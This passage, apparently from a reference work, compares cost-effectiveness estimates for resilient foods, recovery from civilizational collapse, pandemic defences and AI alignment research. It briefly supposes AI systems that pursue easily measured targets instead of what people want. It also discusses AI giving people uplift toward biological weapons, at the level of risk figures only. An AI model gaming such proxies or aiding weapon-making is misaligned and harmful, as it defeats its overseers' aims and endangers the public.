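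Respondents also estimated that ALLFED's existing work, which had cost less than $1 million, would prevent 4% of the loss from a nuclear war, while Sandberg estimated 0.4%. When a reader of the 2018 post asked how a set of papers and workshops could prevent so much loss, Denkenberger replied that the survey averages were probably a little high. He suggested that governments might find the papers online after a catastrophe, or that journalists who knew of the work might spread the news that everyone could be fed.

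### Losing electricity and industry

A severe solar storm, a cyberattack or high-altitude nuclear explosions could shut down power grids, and with them most industry, without darkening the sky. Denkenberger and colleagues (2021) put the cost of protecting the American grid against solar storms and such explosions at about $20 billion, and the cost of protecting grids worldwide at around $100 billion. They consider a much cheaper backup that would provide the shortwave radio network, tested instructions for making stoves and farm tools by hand, and plans for moving city dwellers closer to water and food.

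This paper also has two versions. Model 1 combines Denkenberger's judgement with a poll taken at an effective altruism conference, and Model 2 uses Sandberg's inputs. For a near-total loss of industry, the averages are:

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Years for which the preparation stays useful | 25 | 20 |
| Far-future potential lost | 16% | 7% |
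| Share of that loss prevented | 40% | 3% |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million |
| Result in basis points per billion dollars | 1,600 | 8 |

The results here differ by a factor of 200 because the disagreements do not cancel out. Most of the difference comes from disagreement about how much of the loss the spending would prevent. The conference audience thought that $30 million would prevent 40% of the loss, while Sandberg, who doubted that people could still communicate after such a disaster, thought that $50 million would prevent 3%.

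The audience had just heard a presentation on the subject and answered by choosing a range. Half chose a loss of 10% to 100% of far-future potential, which the authors recorded as 30%.

Model 1 gains another 3,900 basis points per billion from smaller disasters that disable a tenth of the world's industry. Nobody asked the audience about these disasters, and the authors instead reused the 13% loss from the resilient-food survey, which was about a 10% fall in food production. More than two thirds of Model 1's value therefore depends on answers to a question about a different disaster. In Model 2, the smaller disasters add almost nothing.

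In Model 1, the last dollar of the programme is 20 times as cost-effective when spent on backup industry as on alignment research, with 88% confidence, while in Model 2 it is one twentieth as cost-effective, with 50% confidence. For the next dollar in 2021, when the field had spent under $100,000, backup industry is 5,000 times as cost-effective in Model 1 and 20 times in Model 2, both with about 99% confidence. Reversing these 2021 results took seven pessimistic inputs in Model 1 and four in Model 2.

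In Model 2, the average dollar spent on backup industry is a fifth as cost-effective as one spent on alignment research, yet confidence that backup industry is the better option is 76%. Both results hold because alignment research does worse in most draws but so much better in the rest that its average is higher. A donor who wants to do the most expected good should go by the average, so on Sandberg's inputs $50 million should go to alignment research, even though a small first grant for backup industry would be worthwhile.

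### The Unjournal evaluations

In 2023 The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published three evaluations of the resilient-food paper, with a summary by Taylor (2023), *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. Alex Bates, a specialist in cost-effectiveness analysis, gave the paper 40 out of 100. Anca Hanea, a risk analyst, gave it 80. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist and former colleague of Sandberg, gave it 65 but did not feel qualified to rate the methods.

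Bates made the most serious criticisms. The paper compares resilient foods with alignment research but not with doing nothing, so a mediocre case for food could look excellent beside a poor case for alignment. Doing nothing might also be better than the authors expect, because if resilient foods would be cheap enough to feed poor people during a shortage, companies could make large profits from them and might develop them without donors.

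Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023) explained in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations* that they wanted to attract new money for resilient foods, not take it from AI safety. They also offered a separate benchmark, Open Philanthropy's bar of 0.05 basis points per billion dollars for its last grant. Their median estimate for food was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar, which they converted to 500 basis points per billion, or 10,000 times the bar. The correct conversion is 2,000 basis points, or 40,000 times the bar. The benchmark partly answers Bates, because it does not depend on the alignment model, but they did not reply to the point about companies.

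Bates thought the cost estimate was too low, calling it "prima facie absurd" for a programme meant to prevent so much of the harm from a nuclear war. It seemed to leave out the cost of spreading the knowledge and supplying raw materials, and the model appeared to assume that food distribution would survive the war. Denkenberger and colleagues agreed that the estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it, but gave no new figure. They had counted only spending before the disaster, arguing that people would spend less on resilient foods afterwards than they would otherwise pay for scarce stored food. If the programme cost ten times as much and achieved no more, the S model's total would fall to about 370 basis points per billion and the E model's to 130. Both would still exceed alignment's 19, but the published average ratios would fall to 2 and 1.

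The paper also gives benefits in the distant future the same weight as benefits today. Bates thought most economics editors would reject it for not testing other discount rates, and the authors agreed that testing them would be valuable future work. Discounting would reduce the value of both options, but it could make resilient food more attractive relative to AI alignment research. At 3% a year, protection spread evenly over twenty years keeps about 75% of its value, while preventing AI catastrophes spread evenly over a century keeps 32%. This advantage disappears if the danger from AI comes within the next twenty years.

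Bates pointed out that the E model is in effect a survey with one respondent, Sandberg, who is also an author and not an expert on agricultural research. Bates suspected that Sandberg had seen the survey results before choosing his own inputs. The authors replied that they had not shown him the S model's inputs, but conceded that people in such a small field may all have anchored on the same early studies. Bates also suggested recalculating the S model without the replies from ALLFED. The authors did not address this suggestion in their response, although it would have been a simple test.

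Bates doubted the claim that reversing the result takes three to five pessimistic inputs, since it holds only if the pessimistic end of each range is correct. The true chance of nuclear war, for example, might be lower than 0.0048% a year. Bates also questioned whether a partly funded programme would achieve anything, and concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI risk to resilient foods based on this paper alone.

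The other evaluators were concerned with how the model treats and presents uncertainty. Hanea asked whether anything might affect both nuclear risk and AI risk. The authors agreed that much could, since countries may use AI in nuclear command systems and a war might destroy chip factories. But they said modelling this was beyond the paper's scope. Janzwood worried that policymakers would read "84%" as a frequency observed in experiments, when it comes largely from combining people's opinions.

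### Later estimates

People outside ALLFED have reached much lower figures. Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun*, which Marie Buhl wrote in 2022 and published in 2023, estimates that a series of resilient-food pilot projects would remove one basis point of existential risk for about $260 million. This equals about 4 basis points per billion dollars, with a 70% confidence interval of 0.4 to 450. Buhl spent ten hours on the first version and another five to ten revising it after comments from ALLFED.

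Buhl assumed a cost of $10 million to $100 million, a 15% to 60% chance that the pilots would lead to strong government plans, and a 5% to 30% reduction in the risk from nuclear winter if they did. The middle values give about 20 basis points per billion dollars. Buhl's own figure is the median of eleven runs of a model whose results varied greatly between runs.

Buhl's estimate differs from the ALLFED models most in the size of the problem. Buhl puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.18% this century. In the S model, the expected loss from nuclear war over only twenty years is 5% of far-future potential, 28 times Buhl's figure. In the E model, it is 2.6% over 75 years. Using Buhl's figure and changing nothing else would reduce the nuclear-war part of the S model to about 50 basis points per billion and that of the E model to 90, both still above alignment's 19.

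In a comment on Buhl's post, Vasco Grilo estimated that completely preventing food shocks from a darkened sky between 2024 and 2100 would increase humanity's future potential by 38 basis points, with a range of −74 to 201. If $100 million prevented 30% of these shocks, the gain would be about 110 basis points per billion dollars. *Increase in future potential due to mitigating food shocks*, which uses almost the same estimate of the total benefit, sets a funding threshold of about 4 basis points per billion dollars. At that threshold, a $10 million project would need to achieve only a thousandth of the full benefit to be worth funding.

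Grilo's range extends below zero partly because of a questionable assumption. Grilo assumes that preventing famine in a country with low scores for social and economic development harms the long-term future by making that country more influential. Under this assumption, preventing famine does harm on average in 59 of the 145 countries studied. Grilo was very unsure of the assumption, and the estimate would presumably be higher without it.

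The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) measures benefits to people alive today instead of existential risk. It first evaluated a pilot study of one resilient food, rating it about 14 times as cost-effective as the charities GiveWell recommends. But CEARCH's *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* gives a 53% chance that the pilot would do less good per dollar than those charities. CEARCH had combined three estimates of the chance of nuclear winter by taking their ordinary average, which the highest estimate dominates. A commenter showed that using a geometric average of the odds instead reduced the result from 14 times to 2.5.

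In July 2024, CEARCH's *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter* recommended persuading governments to prepare rather than funding more food research. It estimates that $1 million of advocacy would prevent about 6,000 deaths, making it 30 times as cost-effective as a typical GiveWell charity. Most of the benefit comes from ordinary measures such as feeding people the grain that now goes to animals, wasting less food and keeping trade open. ALLFED replied that research provides the basis for such advocacy, and that new foods could supply around 19% of the world's calories even without international trade.

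CEARCH and ALLFED also disagree about the likelihood and scale of nuclear war. CEARCH puts the chance of a war with at least 100 nuclear explosions in the United States, Russia or China at 0.1% a year, a sixth of the S model's figure for full-scale war. ALLFED thought this too low and expected such a war to involve many more weapons. When CEARCH recalculated its results for wars with more than 1,000 explosions, its 75th-percentile estimate of cooling rose from 0.7°C to 1.2°C. When it kept the original number of explosions but assumed that burning cities produce much more soot, the estimate rose to 3°C. The estimate therefore depends more on the amount of soot, which physicists still disagree about, than on the number of weapons.

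CEARCH's figure for food advocacy implies about $170 per life saved. The alignment model gives about $60 with its average inputs, counting only people alive today. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that resilient foods cost $0.20 to $400 per life saved, even if the worst that happens is a 10% food shortfall. If only living people count, alignment research therefore costs less per life than CEARCH's estimate for advocacy, but more than the low end of the range for resilient foods.

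## From global catastrophe to permanent loss

A modeller who counts only people alive today can measure a catastrophe's harm by the number of deaths. Modelling existential risk also requires a conversion factor, the share of far-future potential lost, because a famine that kills billions may still leave enough people to rebuild.

Alignment models hardly need a separate estimate of how likely a global catastrophe is to cause permanent loss. Denkenberger and colleagues, for example, count only permanent losses as AI catastrophes. The usual argument for permanence is that an AI system in control of the world could keep preventing recovery. After a nuclear war, by contrast, smoke from burning cities clears within about ten years, and survivors can then plant crops again.

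Under this definition, the probability estimate has to account for whether the loss is permanent. The paper cites a scenario of slow failure in which AI systems pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, instead of what people want. People might notice this and reverse it. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists gave a 12% chance of an AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and a 3% chance of extinction from AI. By those estimates, about a quarter of such disasters would end in extinction, though some of the rest could be permanent takeovers that most people survive. A modeller who used the 12% figure and treated every case as permanent could overstate the value of alignment research by up to four times.

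### The published factors

The two versions of the resilient-food model differ sixfold on nuclear war and more than 400-fold on smaller food shortfalls:

| Catastrophe | S model: average (range) | E model: average (range) | Ratio of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war | 42% (1% to 90%) | 7% (5% to 10%) | 6 |
| Sudden 10% fall in world food production | 13% (0.03% to 40%) | 0.03% (0.001% to 0.1%) | about 430 |

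In the S model, preparing for the smaller shortfalls contributes 2,300 basis points per billion dollars. It would contribute 5 if the model used Sandberg's 0.03% and nothing else changed. In the E model, the same preparation contributes 15. With the survey's 13%, it would contribute 6,600, five times as much as preparing for nuclear war. Denkenberger and colleagues found that the S model's result is more sensitive to this input than to any other.

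The two sets of answers reflect different ideas of how long-term damage grows with the size of a disaster. Sandberg's figures make a nuclear war over 200 times as harmful to the future as a 10% shortfall, which fits a world that can absorb small shocks but not large ones. The survey averages make it only about three times as harmful. Denkenberger and colleagues point out that 80,000 Hours, the careers-advice charity, gave similar figures of 30% for nuclear war and about 20% for slow but extreme climate change. But the climate figure is for a change that would hamper farming for centuries, so it is a poor guide to the effects of one bad harvest.

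Survey respondents were asked for a single percentage covering several routes to permanent loss: extinction, losing industry or cities and never recovering them, worse values that make further catastrophes more likely, and worse values that people build into AI. The evidence on these routes is very uneven.

### Could everyone die?

In *The likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez considers a pandemic that kills half of humanity, a nuclear war and winter that kill 90%, and a war with nuclear and biological weapons that kills 99.99%. She judges extinction within a generation exceedingly unlikely in the first case, very unlikely in the second and fairly unlikely in the third, which would leave 800,000 people alive. She thinks the number of survivors would have to fall to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 before extinction became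 more likely than not.

A population needs roughly 100 to 1,000 people to keep enough genetic diversity, and survivors would probably be scattered. Suppose the 800,000 live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000, it is 45%. These estimates depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If there were a 10% chance of a second disaster that killed every group, such as another war or a new disease, the risk of extinction would be at least 10% however many groups there were.

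Geography is a better reason for optimism. In the nuclear-winter studies Rodriguez uses, temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but by 5 to 10°C in the Southern, so people could probably still farm in parts of Australia, New Zealand, South America and Central Africa. If few people survived, each would also have plenty of leftover supplies while they learned to farm or fish. Denkenberger, one of the experts Rodriguez consulted, did not expect the population to fall below the viable minimum even in fairly extreme cases. Direct extinction can therefore explain little of the S model's 42%, unless the other respondents disagreed with him.

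Rodriguez called the work a first step and spent ten hours or less on most of its questions. One commenter thought she was too pessimistic about present-day catastrophes but worried that a future war might combine millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of biological weapon and billions of killer drones.

### Would the survivors rebuild?

In 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez drafted a piece on how civilization might recover from collapse, drawing on conversations with Lewis Dartnell and Haydn Belfield, two researchers who have studied the question. When she published it in 2022, she warned that parts were probably quite wrong.

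The draft assumes the worst plausible setback short of extinction, a return to hunting and gathering. Farming began separately in several regions once the climate had settled after the last ice age, so Rodriguez expects people would soon take it up again. Industrialization is harder to judge because it began only once, in Britain. Some historians think ancient Rome or Song-dynasty China came close, while others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages and a culture of invention. One case is not enough to tell which side is right, and Rodriguez's guesses for the time between farming and industry range from 10,000 years to a pessimistic 90,000.

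She expects survivors to be 3 to 90 times faster than their ancestors because they would have books, tools and engines to copy. That gives a recovery time of 100 to 3,700 years, or up to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions. Meanwhile an asteroid or supervolcano might finish them off, a risk Rodriguez puts at 1 in 870,000 a year from how long the genus *Homo* has survived. She concludes that humanity would recover with a probability of 97% to 99.99%. (At 33,000 years the arithmetic gives 96%.)

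This calculation assumes that people will recover if they live long enough, which is the point in dispute. It has no term for a society that survives for a million years without industrializing. By 2022 Rodriguez thought such stagnation was more likely than she had when she wrote the draft, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might stay high for hundreds of thousands of years.

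The other common worry is that earlier generations have used much of the coal, oil and ore that is easy to reach. This may hardly matter for metals, since the ruins would be full of refined steel and copper. But burned coal can't be recovered, so if cheap coal was essential to the first industrial revolution, a second might have to rely on wood, water power or deeper mines. A smaller population would have more of the remaining fuel per person, though.

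Past recoveries are encouraging but limited evidence. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez says that Hiroshima and Nagasaki lost about a third of their people, yet trains were running on roughly the second day and telephones worked soon after. But the rest of Japan was still there to help, and there would be no outside help after a global collapse. Population could recover quickly. At 2.2% a year, the fastest growth rate on record, a world that had lost 90% of its people would regain them in about a century.

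Technology can stay lost for much longer. Roman concrete structures remained visible for centuries, but no one made a comparable material again until around 1800. Historians have revised their accounts of some famous collapses. According to an essay in Aeon, ordinary Egyptians had richer tombs after the Old Kingdom fell, and the people of Easter Island did not destroy their own society before Europeans came. But all of these collapses were regional, and neighbouring societies preserved much of the knowledge that the fallen societies lost.

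### Later wars and worse values

Several readers of Rodriguez's 2020 post were less concerned about extinction than about what would happen in a damaged world. She expected fighting to subside once the survivors had enough food. A commenter replied that people also fight for power and revenge, and that survivors would have much to avenge after billions of deaths. Some groups might get nuclear or biological weapons working again before anyone had restored treaties or law and order. On this view, a partial collapse could be more dangerous than a complete one because it would leave more weapons usable.

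Rodriguez also worried about repeated collapses. If humanity has a 97% chance of recovering from each one, it has an 86% chance of recovering from all five in a series of five.

Civilization might also recover but be worse than before. The forum post *Odds of recovering values after collapse* separates the chance that technology recovers from the chance that good values and political systems recover with it. The chance of recovering good values can matter even if technology is certain to recover. In an invented example, a nuclear war creates a 28% chance of a harsher world order, which then fixes its values in powerful AI systems and so wastes a quarter of the future. That alone gives a conversion factor of 7%, the same as Sandberg's.

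Values might not get worse after a catastrophe. A literature review, *Democratic Resilience*, reports that more participatory societies have tended to recover better from major catastrophes such as large volcanic eruptions. Australia and New Zealand, both democracies, are among the countries best placed to survive a nuclear winter. If such countries led the rebuilding, the world might end up about as free as it was before.

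This route also makes tractability harder to estimate. Resilient foods could stop people from fighting over the last grain stores, but they would not reduce the hatred and fear left by the bombing. The more of the 42% that comes from the war rather than the famine, the less plausible it is that food preparation would prevent 30% of the loss.

### Splitting the survey answer in two

Denkenberger's first version of the model, in 2017, counted only collapse without recovery. It multiplied a roughly 20% chance that a nuclear war would ruin agriculture, an about two-in-three chance that civilization would then fall, and a chance of non-recovery that ranged from 0.3% to 30% and averaged about 8%. The product is a conversion factor of about 1%. Denkenberger and colleagues write that they later recognized other routes to long-term harm and widened the question to include them. The survey average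 of 42% is about forty times as high, so either the respondents thought collapse without recovery was much more likely than Denkenberger did in 2017, or most of their estimate comes from later wars and worse values.

To isolate the effect of non-recovery, the table assumes a 50% chance that a full-scale nuclear war causes collapse and keeps every other nuclear-war input from the two models. For comparison, alignment research scores 19 basis points per billion dollars.

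| Chance of no recovery | Conversion factor | S model, basis points per billion | E model, basis points per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 520 | 2,800 |
| 3% | 1.5% | 52 | 280 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 17 | 93 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Lowering the conversion factor from 30% to 1% cuts the value of resilient foods thirtyfold. They then fall slightly behind alignment research in the S model. In the E model they are still five times as cost-effective, because Sandberg expects the preparation to last longer and cost less. The 3% and 0.01% rows match the two ends of Rodriguez's range, so her estimates alone are compatible with either ranking. If only nuclear war is counted, resilient foods are more cost-effective than alignment research as long as the conversion factor is above about 0.55% in the S model or 0.1% in the E model.

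Someone unsure which row is right should average the chances, and the high figures largely determine the average. Weighting 30% and 1% equally gives 15.5%, and the S model's result is then about 270 basis points per billion. Rodriguez's evidence therefore favours alignment only if it rules out the high figures almost completely. A 10% chance that the probability of non-recovery is as high as 30% would keep food ahead of alignment.

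In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates the existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human aims. The S model's 0.6% annual chance of nuclear war compounds to 45% over a century, which combined with Ord's estimate implies a conversion factor of 0.2%. If the chance of war over the century is instead 5%, the implied factor is 2%. The S model's break-even point lies between these two factors.

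### Lives now or the long-run future

Even if resilient foods would save vast numbers of people, a critic can doubt that they belong in this comparison. If humanity almost always recovers, feeding survivors prevents terrible suffering but changes the distant future very little. Denkenberger and colleagues partly agree about the smaller shortfalls, which they think are unlikely to cause extinction. They think preparing for these could be justified on short-term grounds alone and paid for from ordinary disaster and aid budgets. They cite an estimate that such a shortfall would kill 500 million people.

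The best reply is that even a catastrophe the world recovers from could do permanent harm, because a poorer and more divided world may be worse at handling the next danger, most obviously AI. Suppose a nuclear war raised the later risk from AI by half, from the alignment model's 5.7% to about 8.6%. That would destroy a further 2.9% of far-future potential even if every country had rebuilt. If food preparation prevented 30% of this effect, the share used in the S model for harm from nuclear war in general, it would be worth about 100 basis points per billion dollars, five times the figure for alignment research.

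A war could also reduce the risk from AI. If it wrecked chip factories, it might delay powerful AI for decades and give researchers longer to make it safe. If the war halved the risk from AI, the same calculation would subtract about 100 basis points from the value of resilient foods. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that a collapse could change the later impact of AI for better or worse, but their model omits this effect.

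## Biosecurity estimates and AI-enabled pandemics

A nuclear winter would probably spare parts of the Southern Hemisphere, but an engineered disease could reach every continent, and whoever released it might intend it to. Pandemic defences therefore address extinction risk more directly than food research does. Pandemic risk also overlaps with AI risk, because AI systems may help people make biological weapons. The best-known cost-effectiveness estimate in this field, published by Millett and Snyder-Beattie in 2017, uses evidence from before such systems existed.

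### Three ways to guess the risk of extinction

No disease has ever come close to killing everyone, so researchers can't calculate the risk from past cases. Millett and Snyder-Beattie make three separate estimates and describe all of them as rough first guesses.

In an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford, the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use these figures as the ends of a range, but warn that they are subjective and probably unreliable. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in the 2022 forecasting tournament, both superforecasters and experts thought biological risks less likely to cause extinction than nuclear war or AI. The superforecasters put extinction from AI at 0.38%, so their figure for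 biological risks must be less than a fifth of the 2% from 2008.

Another estimate starts from laboratory accidents. A detailed risk assessment put the yearly chance that American research on modified viruses would accidentally start a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse and multiply it by four to include other countries, which gives 0.016% to 0.8%. They then assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe. They call this number "somewhat arbitrary", and their estimate of existential risk is proportional to it.

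The remaining estimate extrapolates from past violence. Among terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons, those ten times as deadly are about a third as common. If that pattern continues up to 5 billion deaths, about one attack in 70,000 would be that large. If there is one attack a year, and a 10% chance that so many deaths would lead to extinction, the extinction risk is 1.4 in a million per year. The same method applied to wars gives 0.5 in a million. But the extrapolation runs from attacks with about 1,000 casualties to one five million times larger, so a small error in the pattern can change the result substantially. Raising the exponent that describes the pattern for terrorism from 0.5 to 0.6 would make the largest attacks about nine times rarer.

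### What $250 billion would buy

The World Bank estimated that bringing human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie price a century of this protection at $250 billion. They assume it would reduce the risk of extinction by only 1%, because anyone trying to kill everybody would design the disease to defeat medical countermeasures. That is a sensible reason for choosing a figure below 20%, but no data support 1% in particular.

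Their formula divides the cost by the number of catastrophes expected in a century, the life-years lost in each and the share prevented. With the survey's 2% and a future of 10¹⁶ life-years, it gives:

$250 billion ÷ (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01) = $0.125 per life-year

The table shows the full range, with the results in this reference's common unit added.

| Basis of the estimate | Extinction risk per century | Cost per life-year | Cost per life-year, discounted at 5% a year | Basis points per billion dollars |
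|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $5 to $0.125 | $52,000 to $1,300 | 0.0002 to 0.008 |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $1,600 to $31 | $16 million to $330,000 | 0.0000006 to 0.00003 |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $50 to $18 | $500,000 to $190,000 | 0.00002 to 0.00006 |

Discounting removes most of the value of future generations, leaving only the survey-based figures below $100,000 per healthy year of life, a price rich countries commonly consider reasonable.

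Even the best undiscounted result looks poor beside other spending on existential risk. At 12.5 cents per life-year, the programme reduces existential risk by 2 basis points for $250 billion, or 0.008 basis points per billion dollars. The alignment model's figure is 19, about 2,400 times as high, and Open Philanthropy's bar for its last grant is 0.05, about six times as high. Like Matheny's asteroid system, the programme looks cheap per life-year because the estimate assumes a long future. It is also mostly a health programme, so its low score is weak evidence about defences aimed at the worst pandemics.

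### Other dangers to the same future

The formula credits the programme with all 10¹⁶ life-years whenever it prevents a biological extinction. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that humanity would still face every other danger. Suppose the total risk of extinction is 20% in this century and in every later one. Humanity would then last about five more centuries on average. With ten billion people, that is 5 × 10¹² life-years, 2,000 times fewer than Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume. The programme lowers this century's risk by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so it saves:

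0.0002 × 5 × 10¹² = 10⁹ life-years

At $250 billion, the programme would cost $250 per life-year instead of $0.125. Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a life-year for about $100. If the programme somehow kept removing 1% of the biological risk in every later century at no extra cost, its cost per life-year would fall to $50.

Thorstad gives $1,000 as the upper end of the survey-based range under these assumptions. However, the calculation uses 0.5% for the survey's lower estimate of risk instead of the original 0.05%. The correct upper end is $10,000, which strengthens the objection.

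Oddly, pessimism about humanity's prospects therefore weakens the case for removing any one danger. The usual reply is that risk may be high now but fall to almost nothing later, perhaps because people learn to control dangerous technology or settle beyond Earth. Philosophers call this the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for this century and the next two, and zero after that. Preventing extinction this century would then give humanity a 64% chance of reaching safety, at a cost of about $0.20 per life-year.

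Even a 1% chance that the hypothesis is true gives an expected cost of about $18 per life-year, assuming a 20% risk in every century otherwise. But this result depends on the survey's 2% for biological extinction, at which a 0.12% chance is enough to bring the cost below $100 per life-year. At the highest risk derived from past attacks, the chance has to be about 28%, and at the lowest laboratory figure even certainty is not enough. Thorstad doubts the hypothesis and considers it a striking claim on which much of the case for reducing existential risk depends.

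Thorstad also cites projections that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if current fertility trends continue. If 30 billion people each live 80 years, the programme would cost about $520 per life-year even without any background risk. Like other doubts about the size of the future, these objections affect the comparison with malaria nets far more than the comparison with alignment research.

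### Leaving future generations out

Some people think it is good to help those who exist but not to bring more people into existence. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, calculates what preventing extinction is worth on that view. If everyone alive in 2018 had died at once, they would have lost an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis assumes a 1% risk of extinction from all causes over the century, spread evenly, and supposes that $1 billion a year would remove a hundredth of that risk. Spending $1 billion in one year then lowers the risk by one in a million and saves 247,000 life-years, at about $4,000 each.

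Lewis's estimate using ranges instead of single numbers is $1,500 to $26,000 per life-year, with an average of $9,200. That average is misleading because it is the mean of the cost per life-year across all draws, and draws in which the money achieves little have very high costs per life-year. Dividing $1 billion by Lewis's average benefit of 330,000 life-years gives about $3,000 per life-year. At either figure, preventing extinction is less cost-effective than the best global health charities but more cost-effective than much health spending in rich countries.

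A commenter on the post made a similar calculation for AI. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within fifty years, and $1 billion of safety research removes 1% of that risk, the research saves a life for $125. This is about a thousand times as cost-effective as Lewis's example. Both assume that $1 billion removes 1% of a risk, but the commenter applies this reduction to a 10% risk over fifty years, while Lewis applies it to a 0.01% risk in a single year.

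Another commenter noticed that Millett and Snyder-Beattie have no category between disasters that kill up to 100,000 people and extinction. Most of the harm from past pandemics falls in that gap. In *Cost-effectiveness of epidemic/pandemic preparedness*, Grilo (2024) estimates this harm from deaths since 1500. Adjusted to today's population, they imply an average of 1.6 million deaths and 68 million lost years of healthy life a year. Grilo combines two estimates of what preparedness achieves and concludes that $1 billion a year would prevent about 3.5% of this loss, at roughly $420 per healthy year saved. GiveWell's top charities are about four times as cost-effective by this estimate.

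A reader called the underlying tractability figures "basically made up", and Grilo agreed that they were probably optimistic. Another reader pointed out that Grilo compares an average over many kinds of preparedness with a few carefully chosen charities. The best pandemic projects could still do much better than $420.

Grilo's figures also weaken one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's conclusions. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that reducing extinction risk is at least 100 times as cost-effective as standard biosecurity work, which costs at least $250,000 per life-year in their table. But if their programme prevents 20% of ordinary pandemic deaths for $2.5 billion a year, it saves healthy years at about $180 each on Grilo's estimate of the harm, which is cheaper than part of their range for reducing extinction risk. The same spending buys both benefits, so a government could justify the programme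 without considering extinction.

### Which inputs AI changes

In this model, AI could increase the number of people able to cause an epidemic, make the resulting diseases worse, or change the share of attacks that defences prevent.

The number of capable people is the easiest of these to model. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers attacks by individuals or very small groups. Suppose AI systems enabled another 10% of people with science degrees to make a known virus and helped them plan an attack. Righetti estimates that the number of capable people would rise from 89,000 to 981,000 if nobody took countermeasures. The chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The risk rises less than the number of capable people because Righetti assumes that trained biologists,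 who need the least help, are the most likely to try. Eleven reviewers' median estimates were lower, at 0.6% and 8,000 deaths a year.

These epidemics would kill about 1.4 million people on average, which is a global catastrophe but far short of extinction. If one in 10,000 caused an existential catastrophe, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume for laboratory pandemics, a 1% yearly chance of such an epidemic would add up to 1 basis point of existential risk per century. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's programme would then cost $25 per life-year, compared with about $170 at Righetti's level of risk without AI.

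A sevenfold increase in epidemics affects the estimate of existential risk less than the assumed 1 in 10,000 chance that an epidemic leads to an existential catastrophe. If AI helped attackers create diseases far worse than any known today, and one epidemic in 100 led to an existential catastrophe, the risk would be 1% per century, about a sixth of the alignment model's 5.7% risk from AI catastrophe. Righetti estimates that AI systems that also helped discover new viruses could raise expected deaths to 50,000 a year, but does not estimate the chance of extinction.

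### What experts, novices and developers have found

A larger survey reached similar figures for frequency. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

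The experts' answers imply a 1.5% risk if taken literally. But a forecaster who learns that AI passed the test years early might decide that the test measures danger poorly rather than accept the higher risk.

The best experiment so far gives some support to that conclusion. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete biology tasks. Half could use leading AI models without the usual biological safety filters, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and superforecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

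AI seemed to help a little. People with AI usually got further through the steps, and a pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The upper end of its range for the core tasks is 2.6 times the success rate without AI, which would be a success rate of about 17%. The trial therefore does not quite rule out the ten-percentage-point increase in Righetti's scenario. It also did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and it used models from mid-2025.

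AI developers have been more cautious about their own models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the levels of biological capability at which three companies require stronger safeguards. Anthropic has treated its models since Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make a weapon. OpenAI treated GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as having reached a similar level, although it had no definitive evidence for GPT-5. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its equivalent threshold. These decisions are partly precautionary, so they are not evidence that the number of capable people has risen elevenfold. Anterola and colleagues tried to replace the companies' wording with a common numerical threshold for biological risk but found too little evidence to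 set one.

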